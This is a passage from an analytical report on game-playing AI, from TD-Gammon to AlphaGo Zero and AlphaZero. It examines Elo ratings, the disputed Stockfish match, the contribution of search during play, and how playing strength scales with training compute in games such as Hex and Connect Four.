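| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | 2 ply | Former world champion Bill Robertie | −1 point in 40 games |

The average loss fell from about a quarter of a point per game to a fortieth. These averages are imprecise because they come from only a few dozen games played with dice, but experts also thought the program had improved. Robertie thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the world's best players and would be the favourite in a long session because it never got tired. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought it judged complex positions far better than he did. He claimed an advantage only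 in technical positions where a person could calculate the best play.

Move-by-move analysis suggests that TD-Gammon may already have passed Robertie. According to *TD Gammon*, the program lost 0.163 points a game to errors in moving checkers, against his 0.188, and 0.013 to errors in doubling the stakes, against his 0.081. Analysts find such errors with rollouts, in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice. The program that plays a rollout also makes mistakes, but Tesauro reports that experts trusted the results for most positions, even from programs of intermediate strength, though they trusted such programs less on doubling.

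Hand-made inputs, more training with a larger network, and deeper lookahead had all made TD-Gammon stronger. Version 3.0 had the same network size and number of training games as 2.1 but looked three plies ahead, and it was an estimated 0.07 to 0.08 points a game better than version 2. None of these gains depended on the program being weaker than its human opponents. By then, human experts were learning from it. For thirty years, they had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a single checker to an exposed point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured moving one of the back checkers instead, and within a few years tournament players had almost completely switched.

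Tesauro did not expect the method to carry over easily to chess or Go. Dice force a learner to face varied positions and ensure that even random play eventually finishes a game. Without dice, a program that only plays itself might explore a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against its own play. Earlier researchers had found such failures in draughts and Go. Silver and colleagues report in the AlphaGo Zero paper that self-play Go programs such as NeuroGo and RLGO had never got beyond a weak amateur level.

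### AlphaGo Zero's first three days

AlphaGo Zero's first run used the smaller of the two networks DeepMind tried, with 20 blocks of layers. It lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Silver and colleagues report that it improved smoothly, without the oscillation or sudden forgetting that earlier work on self-play had led researchers to expect.

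After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time each. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games, running on four of Google's specialised chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee has no exact Elo equivalent, but it implies a minimum gap. A player who wins 97 per cent of games on average has about a one in twenty chance of winning 100 in a row, and 97 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. So AlphaGo Zero was very probably at least 600 points stronger in that match, only a day and a half after its training curve reached AlphaGo Lee's level. The programs had far more thinking time in the match than in the games used for the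 training curve, which may have helped one more than the other, but the result shows no sign that improvement had stalled.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero went greedily for captures, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned which groups of stones can survive and how to build influence and territory, and by 70 hours it was fighting several connected battles at once. It learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run right across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early. It also found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, used some of them heavily for a while, and later came to favor variations that nobody had known.

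### The forty-day run

For the second run, DeepMind doubled the network to 40 blocks, started again from random play and trained for 40 days. The program played 29 million games against itself. After a tournament with five seconds per move, Silver and colleagues rated it at 5,185. AlphaGo Master came second with 4,858, and AlphaGo Lee was far behind at 3,739. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion, had a rating of 3,144. (The network without search rated 3,055.)

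These ratings allow a rough estimate of how strong the best human players were. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, and a score of 80 per cent corresponds to a lead of 240 points, which would put Lee Sedol at about 3,500. An estimate from five games has a wide margin of error, but AlphaGo Zero's final rating was more than 1,000 points above any plausible estimate of his strength.

A match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master also tests the Elo model itself. The gap between them is 327 points, so the expected score is

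1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 1 / 1.152 ≈ 0.87

AlphaGo Zero won the match 89–11. Chance alone typically moves the score of a 100-game match by three or four games, so the result fit the prediction well, even though the players had two hours each instead of five seconds a move. But the match tested only one moderate rating gap between two closely related programs. It doesn't show that differences of 1,500 points are accurate, or that the ratings would hold against an opponent with a very different style.

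AlphaGo Zero improved fastest at the start of training. It went from random moves to AlphaGo Lee's level in about three days and matched AlphaGo Master after about 21 days. On the tournament ratings, it gained about 1,100 points between those two levels, or 62 a day, and 327 points over the remaining 19 days, or 17 a day. This slowdown came well over a thousand points above the human range.

The program gained less from each extra day of training, but perhaps not much less from each doubling of training time. Training time doubled 2.8 times between day 3 and day 21, and the program gained about 400 points per doubling. From day 21 to day 40, which is slightly less than one doubling, it gained about 350 points per doubling. This difference means very little, because the dates are approximate and the training curve used shorter thinking times than the tournament.

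The curve also can't show why the daily gains shrank. DeepMind lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of positions changes the network, in stages from 0.01 to 0.0001. On the published schedule, the rate reached its lowest setting at step 600,000 of 3.1 million, so the network made only small adjustments for about four-fifths of its training. The gains could have shrunk because of this schedule, the size of the network, or a shortage of improvements left to find in Go.

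### What human data does to the ceiling

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence for this, because the two programs differed in much more than their training data. Silver and colleagues tested the effect of the network's design by training four networks on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one, in which each block's input is also added to its output, gained more than 600 Elo points. Combining the separate policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more. A program that learned from people could also have made these gains. We therefore need a better comparison than this match to support Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo Zero got stronger by discarding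 human knowledge.

DeepMind also trained a control network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games, and paired both networks with search. The control player started far ahead because it could imitate competent play while AlphaGo Zero was still making nearly random moves. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and finished much stronger, although the control network remained better at predicting experts' moves.

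The self-taught network predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the control, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. Silver and colleagues write that the control was better at this, but these figures come from their own table. Training on human games therefore gave the control an advantage only in predicting what a person would play.

The experiment shows that self-play beat imitation of the human games DeepMind had available in large numbers, but it does not show how far imitation of the very best players could go. The human games came from KGS, an online Go server, and the paper describes them as amateur games. A network trained on the same number of professional games might have done better.

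AlphaGo Master learned from human games first, then improved through the same kind of self-play as AlphaGo Zero, and became far stronger than the best professionals. Starting from human data therefore does not limit a program to human level, though training only by imitation does. AlphaGo Master lost to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-made inputs and random playouts to the end of the game, so the loss cannot be attributed to starting from human data alone.

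TD-Gammon supports the same conclusion in backgammon. It used the same hand-made inputs as Neurogammon but learned from its own games, and it was much stronger. Removing human knowledge can still weaken a program. Tesauro's raw-board network, which lacked those inputs, only reached an intermediate level through self-play in the early 1990s.

### AlphaZero in three games

AlphaZero applied the method to chess, shogi and Go with the same network design and almost the same settings. A separate copy trained on each game for 700,000 steps, with a batch of 4,096 positions per step. The table shows when in training AlphaZero passed a strong rival program in each game, with one second per move, according to the 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues.

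| Game | Rival | Steps to pass it | Time to pass it | Full training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish (2016) | 300,000 | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo (2017) | 110,000 | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 74,000 | 30 hours | 13 days |

AlphaZero's three opponents had already surpassed the best human players or beaten human champions. In chess especially, AlphaZero must have passed human level well before the four hours that newspapers reported, and the published results show no sign that its improvement paused there. Independent training runs produced similar curves, so the result did not depend on a lucky starting point.

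For Go, Silver and colleagues reported 8 hours and 165,000 steps in the 2017 version of their paper, but 30 hours and 74,000 steps in the later version. The later run needed fewer than half as many steps, but each took about eight times as long, probably because the program generated more self-play games per step. Neither hours nor steps directly measures how much experience the program needed.

How far AlphaZero pulled ahead after passing its rivals varied greatly between games. In shogi, it trained for another 590,000 steps after passing Elmo, then won 91.2 per cent of their games, which implies a lead of at least 400 rating points. In Go, it won 61 per cent of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which had beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0. In chess, it trained for another 400,000 steps after passing Stockfish, then won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of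 57 per cent and a lead of only about 50 points.

The late flattening was most marked in chess, where the rival program had also been engineered for the longest time. This fits Christiano's view that sudden leaps are rarer in fields that have already had a lot of work. But draws complicate the comparison. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 chess games that had a winner, which suggests it was clearly stronger. The flattening could mean either that it had little left to gain or that the rules of chess turned most of its advantage into draws.

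### The dispute over the Stockfish match

DeepMind first announced AlphaZero's chess result in December 2017. In 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. Each program had exactly one minute per move, whereas a tournament engine normally saves time on easy moves for hard ones.

Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed so it doesn't have to analyse them again. It was running 64 parallel threads and examining about 70 million positions a second. Even if each stored position took up only ten bytes, the table would hold 100 million positions, which Stockfish could examine in less than two seconds. It would have had to keep overwriting results it might have used again.

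The 2018 paper reported a new match of 1,000 games that addressed these criticisms. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time, and it ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score fell from 64 per cent in the first match to 57 per cent, which roughly halves its Elo lead, from 100 points to about 50. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large in matches of this length. DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero in between, so the comparison isn't exact, but the critics were probably right that the first match exaggerated the margin, even though AlphaZero still won under fairer conditions.

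DeepMind checked several other explanations for AlphaZero's wins. One was that it could steer games into openings it knew well, so for the 2017 paper Silver and colleagues started 100 games from each of the twelve most common human openings. AlphaZero won 290 of these 1,200 games and lost 24. It lost more games than it won as Black from one position in the Sicilian Defence, but it came out ahead in every opening once both colours were counted. In 2018 it also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and another with a strong book of opening moves.

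The difference in hardware remains. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and cannot use the specialised chips that AlphaZero needs for its network. Silver and colleagues say one of those chips is roughly as fast as a high-end graphics card of the time, but that the two are not directly comparable. A match at equal cost or equal electricity use might have produced a different margin, and that margin would have depended on 2018 chip prices as much as on the programs.

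## How much of the strength comes from search during play

Hand-built engines passed the best human players mainly through search, and AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may have done the same. Researchers have tested this by switching the search off or changing the thinking time. Others have trained networks to play without looking ahead.

### The AlphaGo Zero network on its own

In the tournament after the forty-day run, DeepMind entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which played without search. Silver and colleagues rated it at 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program with five seconds a move. Under the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 210,000. That rate is too low to measure directly in a match, so the estimate depends on results against players of intermediate strength and is only approximate.

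The raw network was still a strong player. It evaluated only one position per move, yet it was rated just 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion and was rated 3,144 when searching on 176 graphics processors. That gap gives the raw network an expected score of 37 per cent against AlphaGo Fan. Against Lee Sedol, whose rating was roughly estimated earlier at 3,500, it would score about 7 per cent. So AlphaGo Zero's network had probably not reached human level by itself, and the program needed search to surpass that level.

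The network's 3,055 points can't be read as 59 per cent of the full program's 5,185, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. The contributions of the network and the search also can't be separated, because the search relies on the network to pick promising moves and judge the resulting positions. With the same search and thinking time, a program using AlphaGo Zero's network design rated about 1,200 points higher than one using AlphaGo Lee's.

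Much of the raw network's strength also comes from search, because it was trained to predict the move probabilities that search produced. The 2,130 points are what more search adds beyond what the network learned from earlier searches. If the network had learned to reproduce every training search perfectly, it would have played as well as the program did with the amount of search used in training, and only longer searches could have made it stronger.

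Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the same comparison in chess with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design and trains on games played on volunteers' computers. Each pair of players in their tournament played 400 games. In the "value alone" column, the program evaluates the position after each legal move (about 30 on average) and plays the move with the best evaluation.

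| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A search of 400 simulations per move added 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy network, and search added 566 to Leela's. Without search, Leela's policy network was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, so a later and larger network provided about three-quarters of the gain that AlphaZero got from search. Leela's value network came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, using about 30 evaluations per move instead of 400, though each evaluation took more computation. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

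### AlphaZero's thinking-time curves

DeepMind also varied the thinking time of AlphaZero and its opponents, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi. Silver and colleagues plotted the programs' ratings relative to Stockfish or Elmo with 40 milliseconds per move. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than either opponent. Silver and colleagues thought this called into question many specialists' belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for these games.

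AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second in chess, against Stockfish's 70 million, and 40,000 in shogi, against Elmo's 35 million. Its opponents therefore examined 875 times as many positions in both games. But AlphaZero did much more computation on each position, so it didn't necessarily do less overall. Stockfish ran 64 threads, each taking about a microsecond per position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives a figure of 1.77 billion arithmetic operations for a single evaluation by an AlphaZero network, which comes to about 140 trillion a second at AlphaZero's speed. AlphaZero used its computation to judge each position well and to choose which ones to examine.

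The difference in slope may be exaggerated. In the 2017 match, Stockfish had only one gigabyte for its table of analysed positions, and DeepMind may have used the same setting for these tests. A small table does more harm in longer searches. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports that a much smaller table of one megabyte weakened Stockfish by 48 points in games with one minute per side and 95 points with four minutes, compared with the largest table tested at each speed. A table of fixed size would therefore have flattened Stockfish's curve as thinking time increased.

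In a more recent test, posted on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Alsakka (2026) varied only the amount of search used by a small network of 3.45 million parameters and rated it against versions of Stockfish. The raw policy, with no search, scored 2,448, and 800 simulations raised this to 2,734. Each further doubling added about 55 points, up to 2,967 at 12,800 simulations, with no sign of levelling off. This is one person's self-published result, but it agrees with DeepMind's finding that a fixed network keeps gaining from longer search.

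### What extra search is worth in hand-built engines

Researchers have measured the value of search in hand-built engines since 1982, when Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play copies of itself that looked one ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews this work. Belle gained an average of 246 Elo points per ply between depths of three and eight, with no sign that the gains were shrinking. Later experiments with other programs found gains of about 200 to 230 points per ply. Two other experiments found gains of 156 and 109 points from doubling search time or speed.

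These results were surprising, because extra depth brought smaller and smaller gains in Othello and draughts. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued that the same was true of chess. According to Heinz, they thought the programs' frequent mistakes and unusually long games had hidden the effect.

Heinz blamed the small number of games. If a program scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error is

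s = √(w(1 − w)/n)

Each of Belle's matches lasted 20 games. For a score of 75 per cent over 20 games, the standard error s is about 0.097, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 per cent. That corresponds to a lead of between about 40 and 480 Elo points, which is too imprecise to reveal a trend. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

He therefore ran seven matches, totalling 14,650 games, between copies of the commercial engine Fritz 6. The copies had the same settings except that one searched a ply deeper, and they played each opening twice, swapping colours between games. The last column of the table gives the deeper copy's wins per loss.

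| Depths compared | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 | 4.2 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 | 5.6 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 | 4.4 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 | 4.0 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 | 4.1 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 | 3.8 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 | 3.0 |

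The gain from searching an extra ply halved, from 169 points to 84. Heinz found with 95 per cent confidence that the gains in the last four matches were smaller than those in the first three. The deeper-searching copy lost about as often throughout, but it won fewer games and drew more as the search depth increased.

Part of the decline therefore comes from the way Elo counts draws. If draws are left out, the gain falls by a little over a third, from about 300 points to 190, instead of by half. Adam Hair also found a much smaller decline after leaving out draws when he compared the engine Gaviota with a copy that searched twice as many positions (*How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time*, TalkChess).

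Later tests with Stockfish found a similar decline. rebel13.nl's *Experiments* reports matches between two copies of Stockfish 9, one with twice as much time as the other. The extra time added 109 points when the copy with less time had 15 seconds for 40 moves, 83 points when it had one minute, and 45 when it had twenty minutes. The twenty-minute match had only 100 games, so the true gain could be anywhere from under 10 points to about 85, which is too wide a range to show whether the gain was still shrinking.

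The Stockfish wiki gives the result of a match between two copies of the program, one with one minute per game and the other with eight times as much. The copy with more time was 218 Elo points stronger, or about 73 points per doubling of time. It won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5.

Stockfish 9's gains from searching further appear to decline much more steeply when measured by depth rather than time. An extra ply added 254 points at depth eight but only about 30 beyond depth 20. However, the amount of work per ply varies, because Stockfish skips more lines as it searches deeper. The wiki's figures for the starting position show that Stockfish 9 needed 31 times as many positions to reach depth 30 as depth 20, or about five doublings for ten plies. The gains that rebel13.nl lists for those ten plies total 312 points, or about 63 per doubling, which agrees with the tests based on time.

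Another kind of experiment counts how often a program changes its choice of move when it looks one ply deeper. Heinz cites a test in which the engine Crafty still changed its move in 15 to 17 per cent of positions at depths of 9 to 14 plies. The rate hardly fell as depth increased, but the new move isn't necessarily better. Guid and Bratko later ran three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the decline in returns depended on the value of the position and on how good the engine's evaluation was. So no single figure for the value of a doubling will hold for every engine, even at the same thinking time.

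### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a network could play if it learned the results of search in advance. They took 10 million human games from the site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters. Given a position and a possible move, it predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimated winning chance falls into. To play, the program does this for every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected winning chance. It doesn't examine the opponent's replies.

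The network built by Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which they call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. They suggest that ratings may not be comparable between the two groups, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs are better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes. The version on Lichess also had help from Stockfish, which chose among the network's five best moves when all of them looked at least 99 per cent winning, because the network sometimes played aimlessly without finishing the game.

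In this experiment, unlike in self-play, the teacher never improves. The positions came from human games, and Stockfish scored them the same way however strong the network became. In AlphaZero's training, the search improves along with the network. Ruoss and colleagues write that their method is unlikely to do much better than the engine it copies. In their tournament, the network was 412 Elo points behind Stockfish, which gives it an expected score of about 9 per cent against that engine. The experiment shows that a network can store much of what search finds, but not how a program could surpass its teacher.

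Monroe and Chalmers, who develop networks for Leela, trained a transformer of similar size on 500 million games from an earlier self-play run, in which a smaller network searched 600 positions per move. Their network also learned by copying, since it generated no games of its own, but the network it copied had learned by self-play. With one evaluation per move, it reached a rating of 2347, compared with 2299 for the network of Ruoss and colleagues on the same scale. The new network used about a thirtieth as much computation per move, partly because its designers had adapted it to the way pieces move.

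More recent work hasn't changed this picture much. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) again trains a network to copy Stockfish, this time version 17. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that, according to the Leela team, plays at grandmaster level with its policy alone. The new playing test was a 5–0 win over one person rated above 2100. A player 35 points stronger than that person would win five games in a row about one time in twenty, so the result is weak evidence of grandmaster strength.

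### Is progress past human level "only search"?

The gains that took AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero past human level during training came from what their networks learned, not from changes to the search. DeepMind kept the thinking time fixed along each learning curve, at 0.4 seconds per move for AlphaGo Zero and one second for AlphaZero, and the search procedure didn't change during training either.

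Stockfish also improved at a fixed thinking time. In the wiki's tournament of versions 7 to 15, with five seconds per game plus a small increment, the releases before version 12 gained between 32 and 96 points each, while version 12 gained 174. Version 12 introduced a small neural network for judging positions, which the developers had trained on evaluations from an earlier Stockfish. Other changes in that release may have contributed, but the size of the gain suggests that learned judgment helped a lot, even in an engine built around search.

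Better judgment can also succeed where a very long search fails. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, playing Stockfish, built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down. Their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its position as easily winning, and its evaluation stayed high for more than 100 moves. The network's developers chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often such positions occur.

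The weaker claim that these programs need search during play to beat the best people is more plausible, and it was probably true of AlphaGo Zero. In chess, the evidence for search-free networks comes from fast games on Lichess and matches against other programs, which can't show whether they would beat the world's best players in slow games. The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026.

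AlphaZero also needs search in training, and that search depends on exact rules for what each move leads to. The lack of such rules is one reason tree search is hard to use in language models. But TD-Gammon learned through self-play without tree search.

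## How strength grows with training compute

AlphaGo Zero improved less each day towards the end of its forty-day run, but a single training curve could not show whether the training schedule, the network or the game caused the slowdown. To separate these causes, researchers need many runs with different compute budgets, in a game where they know how strong perfect play is. Hundreds of full runs would be too expensive in Go, so the controlled experiments use smaller games.

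### Two hundred programs learning Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-type networks to play Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board until one wins by connecting their own two sides, and there are no draws. Jones made the game harder in small steps by increasing the board size from 3×3 cells to 9×9. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on all of these boards. Jones set its rating to zero, so a network rated −300 is 300 points below perfect play.

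The smallest network had one layer with a single artificial neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different stages of training and rated them by having each pair play 1,024 games. Training all the networks took about 500 hours of graphics-card time. The fastest network to master the 9×9 board needed a little under three hours on one card, and the best networks scored level with MoHex.

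Each training run followed roughly the same S-shaped curve. The network played at random for a while, improved quickly, then levelled off. Many of the smaller networks levelled off well short of perfect play. Jones then plotted the best rating that any network reached for a given amount of training compute, which he calls the compute frontier. The frontier kept rising past the points where individual networks levelled off, because larger networks overtook them, and it stopped rising only at perfect play.

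In Hex, then, small networks stopped improving because of their size, while larger ones could improve until they played perfectly. No people took part in the tests, so the curves don't show where human level lies, but they have no jumps or pauses between random and perfect play. Jones had wondered whether strength would jump when a network discovered some key insight. He thought the absence of jumps might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

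### What a doubling of compute buys

Between random play and perfect play, a simple formula fits the frontier for all seven board sizes:

rating = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · n − 4,400

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and n is the length of the board's side. Multiplying C by ten adds 510 points, which Jones rounds to 500. Doubling it adds 500 × log₁₀(2), or about 150 points, so the expected score of a network with twice its opponent's training compute is

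1 / (1 + 10^(−150/400)) = 1 / 1.42 ≈ 0.70

Jones rounds this to winning two thirds of the games.

The formula also gives the compute needed for perfect play, which has a rating of zero. On the 9×9 board, log₁₀(C) is (430 × 9 + 4,400)/510 = 16.2, so perfect play takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed by 10^(430/510), or about seven, so the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiply it by more than 100,000. Jones could predict the frontier on larger boards from the smaller ones, and the predictions improved as he added more board sizes.

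The exact figures depend on how Jones measured strength. Elo ratings can mislead when program A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. As a check, he rated every network again using only its games against a single top network. The frontiers had the same shape but were noisier, with a gain of 600 points per tenfold increase in compute. The compute needed for perfect play rose nearly tenfold with each increase in board size, instead of sevenfold.

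The two-thirds result resembles that of a simple model, which Jones credits Paul Christiano with pointing out. Suppose each player draws one random number for every unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player has two units and the other has one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. A player with ten times the compute has ten-to-one odds of winning, which is a lead of exactly 400 Elo points.

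Jones suggests that a Hex network may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the network with the better strategy wins. He admits that the fit could be a coincidence. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, uses the same 400 points per tenfold increase as a yardstick, because a system that only makes independent attempts and keeps the best gains exactly that much. The Hex networks gained slightly more.

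### Trading training for search

All these ratings came from games in which the networks searched 64 positions per move. Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 positions on the 9×9 board and compared networks that reached the same rating with different amounts of training and search. A network trained with ten times as much compute needed about a fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same rating. For example, it would need to search about four positions per move instead of 60, though the search can't be reduced below one position.

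Jones had expected a gain in strength to take much less compute during play than during training, and he was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

Training takes far more computation than searching for a single move. One network that learned to play perfectly on the 9×9 board needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position, so a 64-position search takes about 32 million. Raising training from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations adds 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and reduces the search needed for the same strength by about 30 million operations per move. The extra training therefore reduces total computation only after about 300 million moves. Longer search takes far less computation for a single match, while extra training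 makes sense for a program that many people will use for years.

### How large the network should be

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) examines how to divide a training budget between a larger network and longer training. Neumann and Gros used Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles on a 6×6 board and must rotate a quarter of the board after placing each marble. They could compare their networks with a perfect player in Connect Four and a nearly perfect one in Pentago. The networks' hidden layers were 4 to 256 neurons wide, and they repeated every training run six times.

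Neumann and Gros convert each Elo rating into a strength, γ. Player A's expected score against player B is γ(A)/(γ(A) + γ(B)), and a player's rating is 400 · log₁₀(γ), so a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. If ratings rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law, which means it is proportional to compute raised to a fixed exponent. That exponent is the Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400.

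They found two such laws, with almost the same exponents in both games. When networks trained until they stopped improving, strength grew as N^0.88, where N is the number of parameters. The best strength achievable with training compute C grew as C^0.55. Both laws describe the same strength, so the best network size must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or roughly C^0.63. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about four times as large and use the rest for longer training. The sizes of the best networks in the experiments fit this prediction well.

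In Connect Four, strength followed the trend until the networks were within about ten Elo points of the perfect player. As in Hex, progress stopped only at perfect play, but the gains from extra compute were much smaller, as the table shows. The table's figures follow from the published slopes and exponents.

| Game or model | Elo gain from ten times the compute | Elo gain from doubling | Expected score with double the compute | Compute needed for 1,000 more points |
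|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 150 | 0.70 | 100 times |
| Random-number model | 400 | 120 | 0.67 | about 320 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 66 | 0.59 | about 35,000 times |

Neumann and Gros do not know why playing strength increases so much more with compute in Hex. The games differ, and Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. They also left most training settings at their defaults, and they acknowledge that tuning these could change the exponents.

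The last column shows why steady gains in Elo can require exponentially growing compute. Each further 1,000 points multiplies the required compute by the same factor again, so gaining 2,000 points in Hex would take 10,000 times as much. On a fixed set of machines, each doubling of total compute takes twice as long as the last, so steady gains per doubling look like a slowdown when plotted against days. This may have happened with AlphaGo Zero. To keep gaining the same number of points every year, its developers would have to keep multiplying its compute or use it more efficiently.

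Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if a rating rises with the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law, so each doubling of compute multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor. The paper conjectures that chess engines may keep improving this way over many orders of magnitude of compute, long after they can beat any human. But perfect play would end the trend in chess too.

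The results also lend some support to the idea that AlphaGo Zero's progress may have slowed late in training because its network was too small. According to Neumann and Gros, the best way to use a fixed amount of compute is to train a larger network and stop well before it levels off. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained through long stretches with little improvement. If the law found in small games held for Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have become stronger than the ones used, with the same training compute.

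Neumann and Gros are cautious about this extrapolation, because Go and chess are much larger games and DeepMind used a different type of network. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, which matters when thinking time is short. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey of such studies, also says the trends may not hold for chess and Go. Few researchers have tested this kind of scaling. The only earlier work on AlphaZero that *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) cites is by Jones and by Neumann and Gros, and its own experiments used Craftax, a single-player video game.

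### Common positions first

In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros looked for the cause of these power laws in the training games. They ranked positions by frequency. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the position ranked n was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0. This is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a language. With α = 1, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one.

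The pattern arises mainly because the game branches. Every game of Connect Four starts with the empty board. The first move leads to one of seven positions, so each appears in only some games, and later positions are rarer still. Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in games of random moves, so it doesn't depend on good strategy.

Michaud and colleagues have a theory of language models that explains how such a pattern could produce a power law. They assume that a network learns skills one by one, starting with those it uses most often, and that each skill takes up the same amount of capacity. A network twice as large can then learn twice as many skills, but it rarely uses the extra ones, so they improve its results less than the earlier ones.

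The game networks partly fit this theory. They predicted the result most accurately in the most common positions and less accurately as positions became rarer. This was surprising because rarer positions usually come later in the game and are easier to solve by search, so frequency apparently mattered more than difficulty. When Neumann and Gros changed how much randomness the trained networks used in choosing moves, both the distribution of positions and the gain in strength from a larger network changed. The theory predicts that the two change in proportion for language models, but here they did not. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that nobody has a complete theory of how errors in individual positions combine to determine an Elo rating.

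In draughts and in Oware, a game in which players sow and capture seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point, then fell. The peak was not perfect play, because Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

Both games start from a single position, branch into a great many, then narrow as pieces or seeds leave the board, so a few nearly empty boards occur in many games. In Oware, such endings make up more than 80 per cent of positions past about the 160th most frequent. The larger networks predicted the results of these endings better than the smaller ones, but they were worse in the opening, where accurate evaluation matters more. The largest network improved in the opening at first, then lost some of that ability later in training.

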